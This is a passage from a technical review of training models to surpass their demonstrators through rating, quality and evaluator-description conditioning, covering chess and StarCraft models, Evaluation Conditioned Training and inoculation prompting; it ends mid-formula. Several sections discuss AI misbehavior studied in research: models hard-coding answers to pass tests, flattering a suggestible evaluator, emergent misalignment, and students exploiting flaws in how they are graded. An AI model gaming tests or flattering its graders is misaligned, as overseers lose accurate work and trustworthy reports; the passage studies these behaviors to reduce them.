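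That guarantee holds only if "success" measures what the operator wants. When returns are numerical, developers often count any trajectory above a threshold as a success, and Russo shows that this can help or harm. In his example, one of 100 options returns 0.9 on average and seldom much less. The other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30% of the time, so imitating successes favors the good option. At a threshold of 0.99, the good option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6.4%, so the student learns to prefer the volatile options and does worse than the behavior it started from. Russo credits Paster and colleagues (2022), among others, with observing earlier that requesting very high returns amounts to "counting on luck".

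Text generation removes one source of luck, because choosing a word always adds that word to the text, but a grade can still depend on luck. A student who guesses on a yes-or-no question earns full marks half the time, and a scorer who sees only the final answer will give a lucky guess the same tag as a sound argument.

### Quality tags and source tags compared

A source tag requires a record of who produced each label and, at test time, some knowledge of which source is best, whereas a quality tag requires a score for every item. Cui and colleagues' judge had to read every document they tagged, though this took only a small fraction of the computing used for training. If nobody recorded the sources, as with much web text copied from site to site, a quality tag may be the only choice.

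The two kinds of tag also give different results when labelers have specialized skills. Suppose half of the questions are about law and half about medicine, and two labelers answer all of them. C gets all of the legal questions right but only half of the medical ones, and D does the reverse. The table shows how often a student would be right if it learned the data perfectly and sampled its answers.

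| Tag | Law | Medicine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag set to C | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Source tag set to C for law and D for medicine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each labeler's average accuracy as the score | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A score for each answer from an accurate judge | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A score for each answer from a judge who makes C's mistakes | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Scoring each labeler by average accuracy loses the specialization, because C and D both score 0.75 and receive the same tag. Scoring each answer preserves it, and the operator doesn't need to know which labeler is good at which subject. When asked for a high score, the student gives C's answers on law and D's on medicine, which no single source could do.

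This method is only as reliable as the judge. A judge who makes C's mistakes gives high scores to C's wrong medical answers and low scores to D's right ones. The student then repeats those mistakes even though D's correct answers were in its training data. Source tags keep D's answers separate, so the operator can still choose them after discovering the problem, whereas with quality tags the operator would have to score the data again and retrain.

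If both labelers are wrong about a topic, a good enough judge can mark their answers as bad by giving them low scores, which a source tag cannot do. But the student then has no high-scoring answer on that topic to imitate, just as the agent at point A had no recording that earned 1. On a yes-or-no question, the student might infer that the opposite answer is right, but on an open question it learns only what to avoid.

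A numerical scale defines what a higher score means, but the evidence that students do better when asked for higher scores is weak. Cui and colleagues' student wrote its best programs at grades below the top, and the walking agents either ignored requests for scores above those in their training data or did worse when they had to use them. A scale with only two values, such as "good" and "bad", has no way to request anything better than "good".

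Korbak et al. and Cui et al. tested quality tags without source tags for comparison. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared quality scores with page addresses on the same web text and found that only the addresses clearly sped up pretraining. *Beyond URLs* found that more detailed quality scores could also speed it up. Faster pretraining does not show whether asking a student for a high score works better than asking it for its best source.

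## Game-playing models conditioned on player rating

Many online games give each player a rating and update it after every game. In the Elo system, which chess uses, the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player who is 200 points ahead should score 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead should score 91%.

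Player ratings already measure the skill of everyone whose games the model learns from, so no one has to judge the moves. Researchers can also test the model without an answer key by having it play. But a rating describes the player rather than each move, so a grandmaster's blunders carry the same rating as their best moves.

### Ratings as an input in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained networks on recordings of people playing it. Players' official ratings run from roughly 0 to 7,000. The researchers kept only the games of players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, which left about 1.4 million games, each with one record per side.

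The basic student learned to predict a player's next action from the state of the game and the player's rating. During games, the researchers set the rating to the highest value to get the student's best play. They also varied the training data and measured how often the student beat the strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat.

| Main training data | Records | Further training | Wins against the bot |
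|---|---|---|---|
| Players above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | none | 84% |
| Players above 6,000 | 64,894 | none | 65% |
| Players above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | none | 51% |
| Players above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players above 6,200 | 89% |

Training only on the top players discarded about 98% of the records. In a separate test, a student trained on a tenth of the records did almost as well as one trained on all of them, but students trained on fewer did substantially worse. So the students in the middle rows probably did worse because they had too few games to learn from. The student could still learn much of what it needed from weaker players' games, as OpenChat's model could from GPT-3.5's conversations.

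None of the paper's main experiments removes the rating or compares different settings of it, so they don't show how much it helps. The last row suggests that setting the rating to the maximum wasn't enough to make the student play like the best players. If it had been, further training on those players would have added little, apart from the effect of leaving out their losses. Mathieu and colleagues describe what this student learns as a smoothed version of all the players' behavior, despite the rating input.

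The researchers also tried tagging each record with the result of the game and asking for a win, but the tag seemed to have no effect on how the student played. Results are a poor guide to skill in this dataset. They point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

### Placing ratings on a line

The StarCraft students played only against bots and other trained networks, so their results don't show whether they reached the human level named in the tag. A chess model called Allie has been tested on this. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, designed it to play like a person of any chosen strength. They trained a 355-million-parameter transformer on 91 million blitz games from the website Lichess. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes for all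 their moves.

Allie reads a game as a sequence of moves, with a vector for each player's rating at the start. If every rating had its own vector, there would be few games to learn each one from, and the network would have no built-in reason to treat 1500 and 1505 as similar. Allie instead learns one vector for a weak player, rated 500, and one for a strong player, rated 3000. The vector for a rating k is a mixture of the two:

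e(k) = γ · weak + (1 − γ) · strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A rating of 2500 gives 0.2 · weak + 0.8 · strong. The formula also works above 3000, roughly the top of the human range. A rating of 3500 gives −0.2 · weak + 1.2 · strong, which lies on the same line, beyond the strong vector.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use the same method for the model Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, but they place the weak vector at a rating of 0 and the strong one at 5000, which they call "engine-level". A rating of 4000 is therefore an ordinary mixture of the two, 0.2 · weak + 0.8 · strong.

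Maia-3 is trained only on games between people, so calling the endpoint engine-level gives it no information about how engines play. Training adjusts the strong vector only through its share in the vectors for human ratings. The endpoints are a way of describing the line, and Monroe and colleagues note that the network could represent the same things if the rating were entered as a plain number. Setting Maia-3 to 4000 is therefore extrapolation, as setting Allie to 3500 would be.

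### Allie's games against people

In an online study, four versions of Allie and an older model, Maia, played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on players from a different rating band. The researchers grouped the human players into 200-point rating bands, estimated each system's rating from its results against each group, and compared that estimate with the group's average rating.

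Three of the four versions of Allie had their rating set to match the opponent's. One sampled its moves from the network's predicted probabilities, and the other two added search. The fourth always had its rating set to 2500 and played the most probable move.

| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
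| Maia, nearest rating band | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most probable move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, more search where people think longer | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

With the best form of search, the average gap was 49 points, small enough that the stronger side would expect to score about 57%.

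The researchers tested model size, training time and the amount of data, but did not remove the rating vectors. The games against 1100-rated players come closest to testing the rating setting. In those games, Allie performed at 1134 when set to the opponent's rating and at 1799 when set to 2500. The version set to 2500 also had the advantage of always playing its most probable move, but against 2500-rated players, where both versions had similar rating settings, that advantage was worth only 124 points. The rating setting therefore probably accounts for much of the difference.

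Setting the rating to 2500 did not make the network play at that level. Without search, the version that sampled its moves performed 364 rating points below its 2500-rated opponents. Against all players rated above 2400, it scored 11.1%.

Allie also learned from human games to predict who will win from a given position and how long a person would think about the next move, and the search uses both predictions. It tries out promising continuations, judges the resulting positions with the win prediction, and shifts toward moves with better prospects. It examines 50 continuations per move on average, and in the best version the number depends on the predicted thinking time. None of the training labels came from a chess engine.

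### Copying a move without the calculation behind it

Strong players calculate ahead, so a grandmaster might reject an obvious capture because of a reply several moves later. The game record shows only the move the grandmaster chose. Without search, a model trained on these records has to predict that move in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it can't find the reply that makes the capture bad, it will give the capture some probability.

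Even a small chance of blundering on each move adds up over a game. A student that blunders on 2% of its moves has a 55% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. Players who faced Allie often complained of late blunders, and one described a sacrifice that "seemed to come out of nowhere".

Sampling an occasional bad move explains only part of the shortfall. Playing the most probable move instead recovered about a third of the 364 points, so many of the remaining errors must have been the network's first choice. Searching equally on every move recovered half of the shortfall, and concentrating the search on positions where people think longer eliminated it. This is consistent with Allie lacking the expert's calculation in difficult positions.

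Networks can play very well without search if they are trained on better labels. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier networks that reached grandmaster strength after learning from a strong engine. Their own network, trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself, did better than those networks in a tournament, with a single pass per move. For each position, it learned the share of Leela's search that went to each possible move. A human blitz game gives the model only one move per position, which the player chose in a hurry. Part of Allie's shortfall may therefore come from how little a human move reveals about the reasons for it.

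*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined what the rating changes inside Maia-3. Litman raised the rating of an eight-layer version from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. At each setting, he disabled the attention heads (the components that combine information from different squares) one at a time and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered.

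For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. Litman compares this with a finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But using deeper layers isn't the same as planning further ahead. In a separate set of puzzles, the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, which is evidence that the shift doesn't reflect planning further ahead.

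### Settings above any human rating

The Maia-3 paper measures how often the model's most probable move matches the move a person played. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search, and its advantage was larger for stronger players. The paper doesn't report the model's playing strength at any rating, human or higher, and move matching can't test a rating of 4000 because no person has played at that rating. The highest rating group in Maia-3's training data contains everyone above 2600. In Allie's online study, no version had a setting above the human range.

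Such a setting could work if mistakes become steadily less common as ratings rise. Suppose a network choosing between a good move and a blunder gives the good move a probability of 50% at a rating of 1500 and 88% at 2500. The log-odds of the good move have then risen from 0 to about 2. If they rise by another 2 over the next thousand points, the probability at 3500 will be about 98%.

Nothing in the training makes the trend continue, though. In Litman's results for knight forks, raising the rating from 700 to 800 moved the average depth by 0.169 layers, while raising it from 2400 to 2500 moved it by only 0.013, even though both steps move the rating vector the same distance. A trend can also favor worse moves. If stronger players increasingly prefer a fashionable but inferior opening, extrapolation would make the student prefer it even more.

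Researchers could test whether the rating input affects playing strength by setting it to 2500, 3000, 3500 and 4000 in one network and having the network play engines of known strength at each setting. They would need to leave out search, which could improve the results whether or not the rating input had any effect.

### A majority vote among weaker players

A model can also outplay the people whose games it learned from without being given their ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Allie's developers) trained three 50-million-parameter networks on Lichess games written out as text, without the players' ratings. The first network learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500.

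The researchers varied the temperature, τ, which controls how strongly the student favors its most probable moves:

probability of playing move y ∝ p(y)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the student samples from the probabilities it learned, and near τ = 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a favorite blunder, different for each player. The student learns to give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. It plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 57% at τ = 0.5 and 84% at τ = 0.25. Near τ = 0 it almost always plays the best move, even though each player usually blunders.

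The researchers estimated each network's strength from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

To see where the gain came from, the researchers compared the weakest network's moves at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The improvement was small in most positions and larger in a few, sometimes more than 5 points. This is what one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

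Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because the players in its training data made less varied choices. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player who does so. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the choices of players up to 1500 were less varied than those in the other two datasets. But those positions came mostly from openings and endgames, and three datasets are too few to establish that variety was the cause.

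Allie's results also suggest that voting helps less at higher ratings. When conditioned on a rating of 2500 and playing its most probable moves, Allie performed at 2260, so voting did not raise it even to the level of players with that rating.

### Estimating skill from the moves

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses the record of who made each move to estimate the skill of each demonstrator, meaning a person or program that supplied recorded behavior. Voting, by contrast, gives every recorded move the same weight. As in the formula that Ghiasvand and colleagues use for labelers, demonstrators follow a shared policy with a probability equal to their expertise and otherwise act at random. Here, though, expertise can change with the situation. The model calculates it from a list of the skills the situation requires and a list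 of the demonstrator's abilities, and it learns both lists. At test time the student follows only the shared policy, which amounts to setting the expertise to 1.

The clearest test of situation-dependent expertise was a simulation with three tasks: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava and walking to a target. Each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task. On the other two tasks, each demonstrator took the expert's action with some probability and otherwise acted at random. The table gives average rewards.

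| Chance of acting expertly outside own specialty | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The student surpassed the best demonstrator only when the demonstrators were poor outside their specialties. With the chance at 1%, ordinary imitation scored 0.10. A version that gave each demonstrator the same expertise in every situation scored 0.19, and one that ignored their identities scored 0.10, so the method needed both the demonstrators' identities and how their expertise varied by situation. The simulation suited the method unusually well, because the demonstrators made their mistakes exactly as the formula assumes.

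On human data, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single expertise value, because letting it vary with the situation had not improved performance. In one experiment, six people of varying skill operated a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of the operators' data, their model scored 66.4 on average, versus 61.6 for the best method that ignored expertise. With everyone's data, both scored 78.0.

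The researchers also applied the method to chess endgames with only kings and pawns. They sorted the players into five groups by rating but did not tell the model which group was strongest. It ranked all five correctly, with estimated expertise ranging from 0.9207 to 0.9329. The model itself played poorly. Its average move worsened Stockfish's evaluation by the equivalent of 3.27 pawns, compared with 4.00 for ordinary imitation. The method can therefore rank players correctly without learning to play as well as they do.

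Even in theory, the shared policy isn't always identifiable. Suppose that, with three possible actions, the best demonstrator chooses the first 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The demonstrator could be playing perfectly, if the ideal policy mixes actions in those proportions. Or the ideal policy could be to always choose the first action, and the demonstrator could have an expertise of 0.7 and otherwise pick at random, since 0.7 + 0.3 / 3 = 0.8. The researchers prove that the student can recover the right policy if it is given the skills each situation requires and those skills overlap enough between situations.

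### Why a common mistake survives

Both methods find what the demonstrators have in common, including shared mistakes. Suppose the three chess players from the temperature example all make the same blunder 60% of the time. At τ = 1 the student also makes it 60% of the time, but near τ = 0 it makes it almost always, so lowering the temperature makes the student worse than any of the players.

Beliaev and colleagues' formula can't correct this blunder either. Because it treats errors as random, it fits the data best when the shared policy favors the wrong move that everyone usually makes. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

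Game results can show that a move is bad even when every player would choose it. In the StarCraft experiments, the student that only imitated players had an Elo rating of 1380, on a scale where the built-in bot had 1000. Three students that also used the results of the recorded games, either in training or to search ahead during play, reached between 1548 and 1578. AlphaStar, an earlier system that continued to learn by playing new games, reached 2968. It also used far more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three races, so learning from new games may not explain the whole difference.

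## Describing an evaluator that was never used in training

A chess model trained on games labeled with human ratings can only extrapolate from those ratings when it is given a higher one, such as 4000. A description in words might work where a number fails, because a language model can interpret it using what it learned from text it was already trained on. Harris and colleagues rely on this in Evaluation Conditioned Training (ECT), which gives the model a description of each example's evaluator during training and a description of a better evaluator at test time.

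*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* bases its case for ECT on two premises. The first is that it is easier to describe a flawed evaluation accurately than to build one that reliably teaches the right behavior. A company may not be able to afford raters who check every fact, but it can truthfully write that the rater spent one minute on the reply. The second is that highly intelligent models already know what they need to know to behave well, and training only has to get them to use that knowledge.

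Some evidence supports the second premise. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave base models (language models without fine-tuning) a few examples and asked them to predict how an outside judge would score their own answers. The predictions were well above chance on three benchmarks. But that judge was real, and a model can predict its scores without knowing what a better judge would say.

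One objection to the first premise is that the student will exploit whatever the description gets wrong. Harris and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that accurate descriptions are still easier to produce than accurate feedback, and that ECT only has to improve alignment, not solve it. They also expect the student to discover flaws that nobody listed. If one-minute raters reward confident mistakes, the student can learn to associate that habit with them. But if ten-minute raters reward confident mistakes just as often, the student's only reason to expect an ideal rater not to is the ordinary meaning of a word like "ideal".

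### News articles with four political slants

For their first experiment, Harris and colleagues used a language model to generate roughly 1,900 short news articles, each with a randomly chosen slant: strong left, center left, center right or strong right. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on these articles. Every training prompt included a request for an unbiased article on the topic. The first copy received only this request. The ECT copy also received a description of an evaluator whose slant matched the article's. The third copy received a description chosen at random from the same four, so it gave no information about the article's slant.

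At test time, the second and third copies received a description of an unbiased evaluator, which neither had seen before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated articles on 200 new topics for bias from 0 to 10 and marked each article's objectivity as a pass, partial pass or fail.

| Student | Average bias, relative to plain fine-tuning | Articles that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 100% | 27% |
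| Shuffled descriptions | 79% | 23% |
| ECT | 46% | 0% |

ECT lowered the average bias by 53.9% compared with plain fine-tuning and by 41.8% compared with shuffled descriptions, so the shuffled student was already about 21% less biased than the plain one. Roughly two-fifths of the 53.9% reduction therefore didn't depend on learning which description went with which slant. The ECT student was less biased than the plain student on 85% of topics but less biased than the shuffled student on only 60.5%, so much of its advantage over the shuffled student probably came from avoiding the most slanted articles.

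It is less clear that the student extrapolated. If the four slants sit at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line, "unbiased" is at 0, in the middle of the training range. A student could reach 0 by blending what it learned about the center left and the center right. Harris and colleagues respond that they were interpolating on the political spectrum but extrapolating on the amount of bias, since training covered 1 and 2 and the test was at 0. They suspect this may be a good design, because a student might extrapolate better when the new description lies, in some sense, among familiar ones. Both accounts fit the results. Training only on left-leaning articles would help distinguish them, because 0 would then lie outside the training range on both scales.

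The student may also have returned to how it behaved before fine-tuning, when the same Llama model, given the unbiased description, had an average bias of 2.25 and passed 97.5% of the time. ECT connects each slant to a description, so any unfamiliar description might stop the student from slanting its articles. The shuffled student doesn't test this, because it learned to write slanted articles under every description. A better test would describe an evaluator who cares only about spelling. If that lowered the bias as much as "unbiased" did, the meaning of the description would not explain the result.

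When a reader objected that ECT had only recovered an ability that fine-tuning destroyed, the developers agreed that this was technically true. They had exaggerated the bias so that a cheap experiment could show an effect. They had in mind a developer who wants to train on the available articles even though all of them are badly biased. They did not consider the model before fine-tuning a proper baseline, because its earlier training had included less biased text than this scenario assumes is available.

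They also argued that nobody could prove that ECT brings out more ability than other training could. Proof would require a way to recognize the better behavior, and a developer who had one could train on that behavior directly. They acknowledged that an experiment can get around this by pretending that good data are unavailable. Researchers could reserve a reliable answer key for grading and choose a task that the untouched model does badly. The developers also agreed to compare ECT with a student fine-tuned on only the least biased articles, a comparison missing from their first experiment.

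### Addition problems and a suggestible evaluator

The second experiment used a task that the model did badly before training. Qwen 2.5 7B had to judge, without showing any work, whether a proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. The student learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s.

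| Proposed answer | Reward for calling it right | Reward for calling it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1, or s if s is above 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt gave s as a percentage of 1.5, so the student was trained on values from 33% to 100%. At test time, the researchers set the percentage to 0%.

Setting s to 0 goes outside the training range but requires almost no new behavior. When a proposed answer is wrong, an honest reply scores 1 and a flattering reply scores s, so honesty scores higher whenever s is below 1. Training already covered part of that range, from 0.5 up to 1. A student that is sure of its arithmetic should therefore behave the same way at 0 as at 0.5.

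An unsure student has slightly more to work out. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the proposed answer is right. For s below 1, calling the answer right earns p + (1 − p)s on average, and calling it wrong earns 1 − p. Calling it wrong is therefore better when

p < (1 − s) / (2 − s).

The threshold is 1/3 at s = 0.5, the lowest trained setting, and 1/2 at s = 0, the test setting. If the student thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right, it should accept the answer at s = 0.5 and reject it at s = 0. The test requires new behavior only on answers that the student thinks have between a 1/3 and a 1/2 chance of being right.

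ECT produced less flattery and higher accuracy than either plain reinforcement learning or training with shuffled percentages. But the reward scheme gave the students trained in those other two ways little incentive to be honest. If the values of s were evenly spread, calling a wrong answer right earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. Accepting every answer therefore earned more on average if a student was at all uncertain about the arithmetic.

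Lower percentages brought the ECT student's flattery close to zero, but flattery rose slightly again when the percentage was around 0%. Harris and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that generalization may weaken as the setting moves further from the training range, and that a stricter evaluator can't demand better work on a task with only two possible answers. The game-playing agents had a similar problem when asked for higher returns than those in their data.

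The news experiment needed little tuning and still worked after small changes in wording. The addition experiment worked well only after the researchers expressed suggestibility as a percentage, put the description in bold type, tuned the training settings and added a large bonus for varied answers. Without that bonus, the student could settle early on a strategy that ignored the description.

### Telling an untrained model that it is an expert

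Descriptions may do little until training connects them to behavior. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen model judged 60.4% of the proposed answers correctly with no description, but 52.7% when the prompt described an evaluator with 0% suggestibility.

Many users try something similar by telling a model that it is an expert. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and math. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the instruction helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

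Other results depend on the model. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an expert role raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 84.1% to 85.6%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B went from 75.6% to 75.4%. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), accuracy on the same exam fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and to 66.3% with a long one.

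Hu and colleagues also found that a "Safety Monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. They conclude that such roles improve tone, format and caution, which models learn in fine-tuning, but interfere with recalling facts. If they are right, describing an evaluator should work well for tasks like writing without a political slant. Success on such tasks would be limited evidence that describing "an evaluator who is never wrong" could make a student more accurate.

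### Describing the bad behavior instead

ECT builds on inoculation prompting, which also changes the training prompts. During training, the developer instructs the model to produce the bad behavior that the examples contain, then removes this instruction at test time. Inoculation prompting avoids the hardest part of ECT because the developer doesn't have to describe an ideal evaluator.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. In some runs, they prompted the model to write code that passed only that test. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model later wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It could still learn from those examples how to follow instructions and write valid code. The method also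 reduced reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with wrong answers in math, and toxicity in replies to Reddit posts.

The explanation is that a model already cheating on request has little left to learn from examples of cheating. Wichers and colleagues express this as

change in ordinary behavior = k · (T − E),

where T is how strongly the training data show the bad trait, E is how strongly the untrained model shows it under the training prompt, and k is the share of the learned change that remains without the prompt. Suppose the data score 90 for the trait and k is 1. If the untrained model scores 0 under a neutral prompt, training raises the trait by 90 points. A prompt that already brings it up to 80 leaves an increase of only 10.

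The formula is rough, but it fits part of the evidence. In four of the five cases, prompts that brought out more of the bad behavior before training also worked better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the cheating programs with Qwen 2, no prompt made the model cheat before training, yet some still worked. Small changes in wording could matter too. In the math task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

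Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the effect can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Researchers have also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut the rate of emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

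Some of this benefit may come from any change in the prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated or extended seven of these experiments and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In several of them, an irrelevant prompt also weakened the trait at test time, because the student had learned to show it mainly when that prompt was present. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways reduced this side effect and often restored the good trait, but usually brought back some of the bad one too. ECT's shuffled descriptions control for part of this problem, because they change between training and testing in the same way as the accurate ones.

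The bad behavior can also return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Removing bad behavior also doesn't necessarily produce a good answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake on a math test rebuilt to prevent shortcuts.

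Harris and colleagues see two advantages in ECT over inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know in advance which bad behavior to name, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. ECT only requires the developer to know how the evaluation works. ECT also trains the student on evaluators of different quality, so the student might learn what a better evaluator rewards, not only what to avoid.

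The first advantage depends on why inoculation works. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, one of the project's researchers argued that it works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, not by making the instructions match what training rewards, which was the original theory. When the prompt does this, E is larger than T in the formula, and training pushes the trait down. An accurate description of a hurried rater may not have that effect, because it may bring out very little flattery before training.

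Mallen, a coauthor of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, notes that the team needed quite specific prompts for supervised fine-tuning, while general ones worked well when a model learned from its own outputs. Tan and colleagues got good results in supervised fine-tuning with the general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but they were targeting a general kind of misbehavior. ECT's descriptions of evaluators are closer to general prompts, so they might be less effective at suppressing a specific form of cheating.

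### An evaluator that cannot exist

A student might also treat the description as false. Suppose raters who had only a few minutes labeled every training example, and the operator now describes a panel of experts with unlimited time. A capable student might have learned that no company could provide such a panel. It could then interpret the description as referring to whichever evaluator the company really uses, and keep producing outputs that evaluator would rate highly.

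Harris and colleagues distinguish two ways a student could use a description. It could use the description to look up what it knows about a real evaluation process, or treat it as a source of truth about how the evaluation works. They expect some of the second, because it includes taking even a little information from the description about an otherwise uncertain evaluation. They also expect the student to rely more on the wording when it can't match the description to anything it knows. They remain uncertain and think the problem deserves more attention.

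The rewards from the addition experiment suggest how strongly a student must believe the evaluator's description to answer honestly. A student might be sure that an answer is wrong and read that the evaluator's suggestibility is 0%, but suspect that the real evaluator has s = 1.2. Calling the answer wrong gets a reward of 1 in either case. Calling it right gets 0 if the description is true and 1.2 if it is false. A student that maximizes its expected reward will be honest if it gives the description more than a one-in-six chance of being true. If the real evaluator rewarded flattery three times as much as honesty, that chance would have to exceed two in three.

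Neither experiment tests this objection. The ECT students were small, the descriptions in their training were accurate, and an unbiased editor is believable. The wording of the description could also make the student less likely to doubt that the evaluator exists. Harris has suggested asking the student to follow its constitution (the developer's written principles) as judged by a team of alignment researchers. Such a team could exist, even if it could not check every answer.

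### Thinking time as a tag

Time is a quality that developers can give to evaluators in small amounts. They could pay for a few hours of careful checking, label those judgments truthfully, and use cheap, quick judgments for the rest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried a version of this before ECT. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people and recorded each as

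h(q, u, t),

the probability that person u gave to question q after thinking time t. The time t works as a quality tag, and u as a source tag.

One task was to answer estimation questions without looking anything up, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. People answered within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise, then another three minutes. The other task was to judge whether a political statement was true, with web search and up to six minutes for the slow judgment.

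The researchers trained several models to predict people's slow judgments on held-out examples. They also withheld most of the slow judgments from training to see whether quick ones could replace them. The table gives mean squared errors for a few of the methods (lower is better). In the columns marked "few", only about 3% of the training cases kept their slow judgment.

| Prediction | Estimates, all slow judgments | Estimates, few | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, few |
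|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Trend over time for each question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network with learned vectors for people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| The true answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Quick judgments were useful. With few slow judgments, the trend method kept about 60% of its advantage over the 50% guess on estimates and about 70% on politics. This method pooled everyone's answers without using who gave them. The neural network, which used people's identities, barely beat the 50% guess.

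Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious limitations. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, and they could not reliably distinguish differences in people's skill from noise. They recommend using tasks where extra time makes a larger difference and collecting more judgments from each person.

The last row of the table shows that predicting slow judgments differs from finding the truth. A model that always gave the right answer with certainty would have a larger error than one that always said 50%, because people remained unsure or wrong even after several minutes.

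The researchers did not try to predict judgments slower than those in training. The trend method could do so by extending each question's line to, say, an hour of thought. But on some questions most people leaned toward the wrong answer, and extending a trend toward that answer would make the prediction less accurate. The same could happen with chess players who prefer an inferior opening.

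## Amplifying the difference between expert and novice

A student trained with source tags can already predict what an expert would say and what a novice would say. To go beyond the expert, the operator doesn't have to invent a tag for a better labeler. Simple arithmetic on the two predictions can continue in the direction that leads from the novice to the expert. This expert-minus-novice contrast gives each answer y the probability

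p(y) ∝ p_expert(y)^(1 + a) / p_novice(y)^a,

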